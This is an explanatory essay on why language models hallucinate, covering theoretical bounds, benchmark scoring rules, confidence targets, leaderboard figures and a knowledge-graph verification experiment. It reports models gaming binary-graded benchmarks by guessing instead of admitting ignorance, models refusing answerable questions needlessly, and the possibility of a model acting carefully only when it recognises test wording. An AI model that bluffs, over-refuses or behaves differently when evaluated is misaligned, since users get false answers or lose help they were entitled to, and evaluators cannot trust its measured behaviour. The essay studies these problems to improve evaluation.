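The standard example comes from formal arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. One set contains the statements that the axioms prove, and the other contains those they refute. A program could search through all possible proofs and would eventually find the answer for any statement in either set. But some statements are in neither set, and for those the search would never end. To avoid running forever, the program would have to give up at some point and abstain, and any rule for giving up would abandon some searches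 that would have succeeded. Imamura confirms that this limit doesn't apply if a system may run forever without replying, but such a system is of little use to a user.

Imamura presents the theorem as an immediate consequence of classical results. It does not apply to some parts of mathematics, including arithmetic with addition alone, where a procedure can decide every statement. It also gives no error rates. The system must leave infinitely many answerable questions unanswered, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add those answers in a table, as in the halting proof. But Suzuki's point applies here too, because those might be questions nobody would ever ask. For any finite list of questions, such as the birthdays of everyone now alive, computability is no obstacle, and the difficulty is getting the facts.

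### From recognising errors to generating them

The statistical results deal with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. Their 2025 paper makes this precise for base models, using the following quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
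- p is the distribution of the training text, meaning how often each text occurs in it. It contains no errors.
- p̂ is the base model, which gives every text a probability. The error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to texts in E.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items come from p and half are random picks from E. The model counts as accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise as rejecting it.
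- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

They prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors when it generates text. If it accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid texts that make up, say, 30% of the training distribution, a model with a small δ must also put about 30% of its own probability on texts it rejects. The valid texts among these can take up at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, because each has at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% must go to false texts. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the test.

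The example of Kalai's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model has no information and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date. It classifies all the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

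The theorem applies to base models of any architecture and assumes error-free training data, so falsehoods on the internet can't be the only cause of hallucination. But the bound is useful only when valid outputs are hard to tell from invalid ones. Models learn to distinguish correct from incorrect spellings almost perfectly, so err_iiv is close to zero for spelling and the theorem doesn't predict misspellings.

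### The singleton rate

To quantify missing facts, Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no pattern, where each question has one correct answer that is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. They call a question a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

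The share of singletons in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch, there is about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. Kalai and colleagues use this method, known as the Good–Turing estimate, in their proof. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be ones the model has never seen. A base model imitates that text, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be unseen, and nearly all of those will be guesses.

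The errors in the proof therefore come from the unseen facts. The model doesn't have to be wrong about the singletons, which it could in principle memorise.

With at least 99% probability, the error rate of a base model satisfies

err ≥ (singleton rate) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays this is 364, so the second term is about 0.0055. With 100 million training examples, ln N is about 18.4 and √N is 10,000, so the third term is about 0.0146. If the singleton rate is 0.20, the bound is

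0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

This is the statistical floor, the lowest error rate that the training data allow for this kind of model. If δ is close to zero, a base model will give a false birthday in at least about 18% of cases. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient method with δ = 0 whose error rate would be at most about 20% on these numbers, so the floor is nearly attainable.

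This floor depends on how often facts recur in the training data, and is close to zero for the capitals of countries, which appear often. The bound is uninformative for small datasets. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative. The bound also assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If users ask mostly about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

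A weak model can also have a minimum error rate, even when the data contain the answer. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of…" from "He lost it and was completely out of…", because both end in "out of". Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two sentences are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence can easily avoid this error, so the error is unavoidable only for some kinds of model.

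### Why the floor applies only to base models

Both statistical bounds subtract δ, so they matter only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the texts that a model accepts make up 40% of the training distribution, but the model gives them only 30% of its probability, so δ is 0.1. Raising all of those probabilities slightly and lowering the others to compensate would reduce the model's loss, the measure of prediction error that pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which this adjustment changes the loss. If δ isn't zero, training can still improve the model, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ if it is flexible enough to make such adjustments.

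Post-training has other goals. Suppose the training text always gives a date when it mentions someone's birthday, but developers have taught the model to reply "I don't know" about people it hasn't seen in training. For those people, the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training text. Then δ is 1, the bound no longer requires any errors, and the model makes none. In the 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues conclude that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated".

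That conclusion uses an unusual sense of calibration, in which δ measures whether the model's output resembles its training text. A model that declines to guess a birthday can still be very well calibrated in the ordinary sense, which is the one users care about.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text wouldn't solve the problem. The theorem already counts such replies as valid, and it holds even when the training data contains many of them. A base model learns how often writers admit ignorance and about what, but its knowledge has different gaps from theirs.

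Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. To prove that some systems never hallucinate, they describe a program with a table of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict Ziwei Xu's theorem, because under that theorem's definition "I don't know" counts as wrong whenever the ground truth is something else. The two papers differ mostly in how they define hallucination. By the definition used here, the program doesn't hallucinate, but it can answer only a tiny share of questions.

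### Innovation and hallucination

A model can avoid the floor by abstaining, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under certain assumptions it can't do so by giving up its resemblance to the training text while still making new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that isn't in its training data. If all the training data are true, a model with an innovation rate of zero never hallucinates, and they prove that a model with any higher rate almost certainly will.

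These results assume that true statements are very rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will therefore mostly produce false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a single unseen statement will almost certainly pick a false one.

The bound shows how strong these assumptions are. If at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of a model's new output is false. More training data wouldn't change this percentage as long as true statements stayed that rare among the unseen ones. Real models do much better on unseen sums because arithmetic has a pattern that makes some answers far more likely to be true than others. This violates the second assumption. The theorem describes birthdays well, but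 not arithmetic, grammar or anything else with rules.

Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't settle the matter for modern systems. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. A person and four language models then judged whether each output could be a review. The failure rate closely tracked the innovation rate. However, this tests whether the output reads like a review, not whether it is true, and such simple models often produce garbled sentences when they depart from their data.

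Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback might break the link. Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a striking example, because it was new, and so counts as innovation in their sense, but Lean checked every step. Even without feedback, other assumptions lead to different results. Das and Srivastava describe work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed that a program given only valid examples from an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. Kalai and colleagues report later work in the same line, which found that, for many kinds of language, a model that generalises must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

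### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the source of the problem in how a model combines what it has learned. He treats the internal parts of a model as bidders in an "auction of ideas", each with some private knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. He then names four properties that an ideal answer would have:

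- It reports the model's knowledge truthfully.
- It shows no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- It draws on every part that has relevant knowledge.
- It is the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

He uses a theorem from economics about auctions and similar mechanisms to prove that, whenever all the parts share some relevant fact and compete to assert it, no way of combining them can secure all four properties. He also proves related results for parts that report probabilities and for transformers.

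Karpowicz gives the example of asking a model about the outcome of trade talks between two countries when it has learned about the talks but not how they ended. Inventing a 15% tariff cut would be untruthful, and answering only "I don't know" would waste what the model has learned. But Karpowicz also considers the reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and the outcome is unknown. He grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. It is the right answer for anyone who has to rely on it, so the example doesn't show that a model must invent anything.

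The version for probabilities relies on Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. Suppose two parts of a model give the word that actually comes next probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The usual logarithmic penalty for prediction error is about 0.51 for the averaged forecast, while the two separate penalties average about 0.65. Karpowicz treats this kind of gap as confidence that the parts did not supply. But the gap also means that the combined forecast was better than its parts were on average, which is why people pool forecasts.

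Karpowicz writes that the theorems don't prove that every model or every query must fail, or that any output must be false. He notes that dividing a transformer into parts differently changes the size of the gap without changing the output. He also leaves experiments to future work. The auction model is a doubtful fit, since bidders have interests of their own, whereas developers train all the parts of a language model together to reduce a single loss. His results may be useful for studying overconfidence inside models, but they add little to the case that false statements are unavoidable.

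### Errors, silence and coverage

The theorems that do constrain false answers are mostly consistent with one another. A system that must answer every question will make some errors, either because a question is undecidable or because the system was never given the relevant fact. If it may abstain, it can avoid errors, but it will leave some questions unanswered, including some that have answers. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions can't be answered. A system that abstains on those questions can fall short of 100% accuracy without making any false statements.

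None of these results sets an error rate for a chatbot that people use. Suppose users ask a model for 1,000 birthdays, of which it has learned 800. If it answers every question, it will be wrong about nearly 200. If it abstains on exactly the ones it hasn't learned, it will answer 80% of the questions and make no errors. A real model will misjudge some cases. If it declines 180 of the 200 unknown birthdays and also declines 40 that it has learned, it will answer 78% of the questions and make about 20 errors. Connecting it to a register with 150 of the missing birthdays would let it answer more questions and make fewer errors. These numbers depend on how developers train the model, what records they give it and how often they let it decline, and no theorem fixes them.

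## How tests reward guessing, and how scoring could change

How often a chatbot declines to answer depends partly on how its developers measure success. Most of the benchmarks they use to compare models count only correct answers, so a model that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that invents a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist after post-training, and they propose a different scoring method.

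### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response. Whatever a test-taker believes, at least one answer must have some chance of being correct, so giving that answer earns more on average than "I don't know," which always earns zero.

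When a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or blank one, even a guess with a tiny chance of being right, such as a birthday picked at random, scores better on average than a blank. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns an average of a quarter of a point.

Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 300, one model declines to answer, while the other guesses and gets 30 right. The model that guesses scores 73% and the one that declines scores 70%, so the guesser ranks higher, even though it gave 270 false answers and the other model gave none.

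The proof assumes that abstentions always score zero, so it doesn't cover trick questions whose correct answer is that nobody knows. It also shows only that guessing maximises the score, not that trained models guess for this reason. It does cover models that can search the web, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and guessing then still scores better than admitting it.

### Ten popular benchmarks

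Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading. The nine include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics tests, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many fields. They also include SWE-bench, in which a model tries to repair faulty software and gets credit if its repair passes a set of tests. A model whose repair breaks the program gets the same score as one that reports it couldn't find the fault.

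The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that admits ignorance can get some credit, but the grading instructions suggest that it may score lower than a "fair" reply containing a hallucination. Language models also grade three of the nine binary benchmarks, and they sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the expected score from bluffing.

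Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four others prominent on public rankings (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also give no credit for abstaining. The paper notes that some benchmarks are also used for training. When developers train a model on GSM8K's mathematics problems and reward only the correct number, abstaining earns nothing in training either.

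Specialised tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more would help much. They contrast bluffing with a model's habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. Bluffing raises scores on nearly every major test, so a single test that penalises it has to counter the incentive created by all the others. Developers also choose which results to publish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, while few report scores on benchmarks for responsible AI.

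### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues therefore want the major benchmarks themselves to change. Each question would state a confidence target, t, which is the level of confidence above which answering pays and below which abstaining pays. A correct answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and an error would score −t/(1 − t). If a model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

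p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence is above the target and abstain when it is below it.

Under binary grading, a model that is 60% sure of an answer gains 0.6 points on average by guessing. With a confidence target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points.

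| Confidence target | Score for an error | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | −3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | −9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The first version of the paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. This is a slip, since 0.75/0.25 is 3.)

Some human exams also penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. But these penalties can be mild. Deducting a quarter of a point for an error on a five-option question corresponds to a confidence target of only 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right. Students then gain nothing on average from blind guessing, but they still benefit from giving an answer they are 30% sure of. That may be fine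 in an exam, but it is too low a standard when an error could be dangerous, as when stating the load limit of a lift.

Earlier hallucination tests also penalised errors, usually without telling the model how much. Kalai and colleagues think the instructions should state the confidence target, which sets the penalty, so that a single model can adjust its answers and do well at every setting. When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily does better under a small penalty and one that often abstains does better under a large one, so the ranking depends on how well each model's tendency to guess happens to match the penalty.

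### Behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it follows the best policy at every confidence target. The model has to give the most useful answer it can with the required confidence, even if that answer is vaguer, but it doesn't have to state a probability. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a battle took place in the fourteenth century, 80% sure that it was in the 1340s and 55% sure that it was in 1346. It should answer "1346" when the target is 0.5, "the 1340s" when it is 0.75 and "the fourteenth century" when it is 0.9.

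An auditor can check this from the outside, by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the results. Imagine 1,000 questions with short answers that can't be made vaguer. The model has a 95% chance of being right on 400 of them, 80% on 300, 60% on 200 and 20% on the last 100. If it is perfectly calibrated in its behaviour, the auditor should get roughly these results:

| Confidence target | Answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
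|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 740 | 160 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 700 | 620 | 80 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 5% |

When the target is 0.75, the auditor needs to check more than whether over 75% of the answers are right. A model that wrongly kept answering the questions it was 60% sure of would get 740 out of 900 right, or 82%, and would pass.

The answers that a model withdraws as the target rises are more informative. Between 0.75 and 0.9, this model withdraws 300 answers, of which 240 were right. That is 80%, which falls between the two targets, as it should. If 97% had been right, the model would be withdrawing too many answers at 0.9. If only 40% had been right, it should have withdrawn many of them by 0.75. A model that gives the same answers at every target is not following the instruction.

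Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass such an audit. The answer depends on how well models can detect their own uncertainty, which has to be tested experimentally.

### AA-Omniscience and the scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis has put part of this into practice with a benchmark of factual questions that scores a wrong guess below an abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, cites the argument about guessing. For the first version, a language model used authoritative sources to generate 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. One question is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models have to answer from memory, so their error rates may be quite different in products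 that search the web.

The instructions reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tell the model to give only the answer, and to admit it if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They don't set an explicit confidence target, because they don't specify how much worse an error is than an abstention. The answer-only format also excludes hedged answers such as "probably the 1990s".

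The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly.
- The net score takes off as much for an error as it adds for a correct answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5.

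Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads on net score with 54, has a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 48. Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, but has the highest accuracy of the models in that ranking, at 68%. Taking the net score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the other figures for Carbon and Fable follow by arithmetic:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
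|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. When Fable gives an answer, it is wrong about 24% of the time, compared with about 7% for Carbon. A ranking by accuracy alone would put Fable first and hide its higher error rate.

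The hallucination rate can also mislead when someone quotes it alone. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. Fable's 69% doesn't mean that 69% of its answers are false. A model that answered 999 of 1,000 questions correctly and got one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because its only failure was an error. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so its accuracy can't be above about 48%.

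These figures change quickly. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Scores have risen over the longer term. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led an Artificial Analysis ranking with a net score of 33. The questions have since changed, but models score about 2 points lower on average on the new set, so easier questions don't explain the rise to 54.

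A model can become more accurate and also guess less when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model's accuracy rose by 8 percentage points while its hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. Because that rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and there were fewer of these, the total number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least a sixth.

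### How far the change has reached the main rankings

Kalai and colleagues want error penalties in the scores that developers compete on. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations on the same test makes up another 5%.

This is enough to make wild guessing lower a model's score on those questions. Suppose a model knows 600 of 1,000 answers and declines the other 400. It earns 6 of the 10 points for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucinations, or 11 in total. If it guesses at the 400 and gets 100 right, its accuracy rises to 70%, but the 300 it misses are all wrong answers instead of declined questions, so it earns 7 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucinations.

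Most of the index is scored differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists four other tests, together worth 45% of the index, that only count passes. One is HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which was among the nine binary benchmarks in the 2025 survey. Its makers revised the questions, but the index still gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

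### Reporting coverage, harm and detectability

Evaluators who expect some error should report it together with coverage, the share of questions a model answers, since a model can lower its error rate just by answering less. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) doesn't count lower coverage as a failure without also reporting how often the remaining answers are wrong. The audit table above also reports both figures. Its imagined model could answer all the questions and be wrong 24% of the time, or answer 40% of them and be wrong 5% of the time. The better row depends on the use, because a wrong answer can do more harm in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz.

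Evaluators could also weight errors by the harm they are likely to do. Kalai and colleagues consider this ideal but impractical for general benchmarks, whose designers can't anticipate every application and user. It is more practical for a company testing its own product. If an error does k times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the right confidence target is k/(1 + k). If a company judged that a wrong load limit does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, it would set the target at 0.99. It could set a much lower target for questions about lobby hours, where errors do less harm.

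A cruder approach separates serious errors from trivial ones. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, checks each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that matters to the task, gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. This suits legal work, where one invented clause can make an otherwise good memo dangerous. But zero is still the lowest possible mark, so a model scores no worse by submitting bad work than by declining the task.

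Evaluators could also measure how many errors users notice. Suppose one system makes 50 false statements in 1,000 answers and its users catch 40 of them. Another makes 20, but they are more convincing and users catch 5. The second system has the lower error rate, yet its users are left with 15 false beliefs, compared with 10 for the first. Evaluators could test for this by giving people a mix of true and false answers, along with the time and tools they normally have. They would count both the false answers people accept and the true ones they reject. The second count matters because users who distrust everything would catch every error but gain nothing from the system.

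### Tests aimed at predicted weak points

A theory of why models hallucinate should predict when they will do it, so evaluators can test the theory on those cases. Ackermann and Emanuilov, who trace hallucination to the transformer architecture, propose benchmarks built around the kinds of question their theory predicts models will fail. Other theories can be tested the same way. The statistical account predicts many errors about birthdays that appear once or never in the training data and few about Einstein's, which appears often. If a base model got both kinds wrong equally often, that would be evidence against that account.

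Such tests can be simple for a company. The property company with the lift chatbot could ask about a load limit twice, once with the inspection certificate among the chatbot's documents and once without it. The chatbot should give the figure the first time and decline the second. Both versions of the question are needed because a chatbot that always declined would pass the second, and one that always named a figure might pass the first. The company could then add an outdated certificate with a different figure and see whether the chatbot mentions the conflict.

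These tests concentrate on difficult cases, so they produce higher error rates than ordinary use does. They are useful for finding where a system fails, but to estimate how often users will get a false answer, evaluators need a sample of the questions users ask.

### When a model refuses too much

Penalising errors could encourage models to refuse too often. A confidence target of 0.5 gives one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. Applied to OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two 2025 models, this rule would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini a score of 24 − 75 = −51. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0, higher than either model.

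That result is more reasonable than it looks. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, people would have been better off without either model's answers to those questions. Zero is also a poor score, given that Gemini 4 Carbon gets 54 on a different set of factual questions.

Needless refusals also lower a model's expected score under a confidence target. A model that is 95% sure of an answer and abstains when the target is 0.75 gives up 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Refusing every question wins only on measures that ignore how many questions a model answers, such as the hallucination rate, which would then be 0%.

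Evaluators can measure needless refusals by mixing questions that a model should answer with questions that it should decline. *Know2Guess* (2026) tests small open models this way. Qwen3-8B abstained every time the benchmark called for it, but it also abstained on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions meant to test abstention. Qwen3.5-9B did best overall. It made the right kind of abstention 92% of the time and refused needlessly on only 6% of the questions it should have answered. So a model can be careful without refusing all the time, although even this one answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly.

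A harder problem is that confidence targets score every abstention as zero, even though abstaining can do harm. "I don't know" may be a bad answer for someone who has swallowed a cleaning product and has nobody else to ask what to do. If an error lost 3 points and abstaining lost 1, the best policy would be to answer whenever confidence was above 50%, rather than the 75% required when abstaining scores zero. General benchmarks can't easily account for the harm of abstaining, but companies that test products for use in emergencies should.

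### Who chooses the threshold

The choice of threshold is a value judgement, and it can decide which model wins. On the AA-Omniscience figures, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon if the target is below about 0.35, and Carbon wins if it is higher. At 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. (Neither model was told to aim for these targets, so both might have answered differently if they had been.)

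However, binary grading also contains a rather extreme value judgement. It sets the target at zero, which means that a false answer is never worse than no answer, and few people who rely on a chatbot would agree with that.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a benchmark's targets can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them. The benchmark then tests whether a model can follow whatever target it is given, and users can set the target that suits them. This is a good answer for behaviourally calibrated models. For other models, evaluators have to publish results at several targets, because any single ranking would favour some users' priorities over others'.

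Stating a target in test questions has a limitation, because people rarely include one when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to be careful when it sees the wording of a test and keep guessing everywhere else. Developers can put a target in the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, but someone still has to choose it. Evaluators should also test the model with ordinary questions that mention no target.

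### Whether expecting errors lowers standards

The scoring proposals would give developers more reason to reduce errors, though some people worry that developers will stop trying if evaluators treat errors as normal. A developer who turns 100 wrong answers into abstentions gains nothing under binary grading, but gains 300 points with a target of 0.75. Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen a lot since it began penalising errors, but this is weak evidence that the penalties helped, because models improved at nearly everything over the same period.

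The worry is justified if evaluators excuse errors because they expect them. The statistical floor applies only to base models, and an assistant can go below it by abstaining, so it doesn't support a developer who might argue that the data make an 18% error rate on birthdays unavoidable. A fairer standard is the lowest error rate that any comparable system has achieved while answering the same share of questions. If two systems each answer 90% of the same questions, and one is wrong in 5% of its answers while the other is wrong in 24%, the developers of the second can't blame finite experience for the difference. Unlike a mathematical lower bound, this standard also gets stricter whenever somebody builds a better system.

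## Whether architecture or training incentives cause the errors

Holding developers to the standard of the best comparable system is fair only if they could have done what its makers did. Whether they could depends on what causes the errors. People use "structural" to refer to at least three different causes of hallucination.

Bowen Xu attributes the errors to learning from finite experience, which a system of any design has to do. No engineer can remove that cause, but the people who deploy a system can narrow the range of questions it answers or let it decline some. Ackermann and Emanuilov blame the transformer architecture. If they are right, researchers would have to replace the architecture or add something to it, and better tests would achieve little. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the error that survives post-training to the way the industry trains and grades models. Those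 practices are structural in the sense that no single developer created them, and a developer who abandons them alone may lose ground in the rankings. But people can change them, starting with those who run the main benchmarks and choose training rewards.

### The case against the transformer

Ackermann and Emanuilov call the transformer a "coherence engine". In September 2025 they described four pressures that push it towards fluent text, true or not:

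- The model writes one piece of text at a time and always has to add another.
- Its attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, favours continuations that fit what came before.
- Pretraining rewards text that resembles human writing.
- Post-training rewards polished, complete answers and penalises refusals.

In one of Ackermann and Emanuilov's examples, a user writes that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. Both names often appear near "astronomy" and "philosophy" in the training text, so a model may write a fluent account of the influence, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that leading models are now less likely to make this mistake because of reinforcement learning and retrieval,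 but they regard these as filters that hide the problem.

In December 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov replied to Kalai and colleagues in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that the incentive account credits models with abilities they lack. On their view, a model represents which words occur together, not what they refer to. When a question concerns something the training text barely covers, the model has only weaker patterns to follow, so it fills in something plausible without detecting a gap. A low probability shows that the wording is unusual, not that evidence is missing. The model also produces "I don't know" by pattern, in contexts like those where it has seen the phrase before. Rewarding abstention would therefore teach the model when people usually write those words, and it would still invent answers where the usual cues were absent.

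A model working from memory can't look at the world, and predicting the next word involves no comparison between a sentence and a fact. But a transformer can still withhold an answer, because the text it has to produce can be "I don't know." Those who say it can't partly concede this when they call abstention a learned pattern. The important question is whether a model can learn to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and only then, reliably enough to be useful. Only experiments can settle that.

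Two of their four pressures also aren't part of the transformer. Developers choose the training objective and decide whether post-training penalises refusals. Kalai and colleagues make a very similar complaint about penalising refusals.

To show that the architecture causes the errors, someone would have to train a different architecture on the same text with the same rewards and find that it makes fewer errors. Older models that predicted each word from only the previous two had an architectural limit that transformers overcame. Ackermann and Emanuilov offer no such comparison between the transformer and another architecture.

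Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, blames optimisation instead. Post-training with human feedback has to combine accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety into a single score for the learning method to improve. The resulting system can trade any of these against the others, so it can't treat "don't assert this without evidence" as an absolute rule. If that is right, a different architecture trained the same way would have the same problem. But Sarma's argument is about whether a system can treat a rule as absolute, not how often it breaks the rule. A model that trades accuracy against helpfulness could still make very few false statements if the penalty for them were high enough.

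### The Licensing Oracle experiment

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* describes Ackermann and Emanuilov's main evidence, an experiment from November 2025. They took facts about 9,538 American rivers from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and generated 17,726 questions with answers. They also built a knowledge graph, a store of 118,047 simple statements such as "the Colorado flows through this state".

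Their "Licensing Oracle" is a program that stands between the model and the user. It retrieves the relevant part of the graph and gives it to the model, which writes an answer. The program then splits the answer into simple claims and looks each one up in the graph. It also checks them against rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim is missing or breaks a rule, the user receives "I don't know".

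| System | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained further on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained further to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with document search | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph search with the Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

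The oracle system was no more accurate than ordinary document search. Its advantage was that it gave no false answers to questions the graph couldn't support, and Ackermann and Emanuilov rate all of its abstentions as appropriate. A second test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, gave almost the same results.

The perfect score for abstention follows from its definition. The system abstains when the graph doesn't support a claim, and the evaluation counts an abstention as appropriate under the same condition. The evaluation also assumes that the program extracts every claim correctly. The graph isn't fully reliable, because a language model filled in about 15% of its attributes. If that model invented the length of a river, the oracle would accept it.

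The December paper treats these results as decisive evidence that incentives can't cure hallucination, but the experiment never changed a reward. The closest it came was training a version of Gemma, a small model, to abstain, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced its wrong answers. Only 56.7% of its abstentions counted as appropriate, but the paper's formula counts an abstention as appropriate only if the graph lacks the answer. When Gemma declined a question because it didn't know the answer, it got no credit if the graph contained that answer. The formula therefore measures how well Gemma's refusals match gaps in the graph rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

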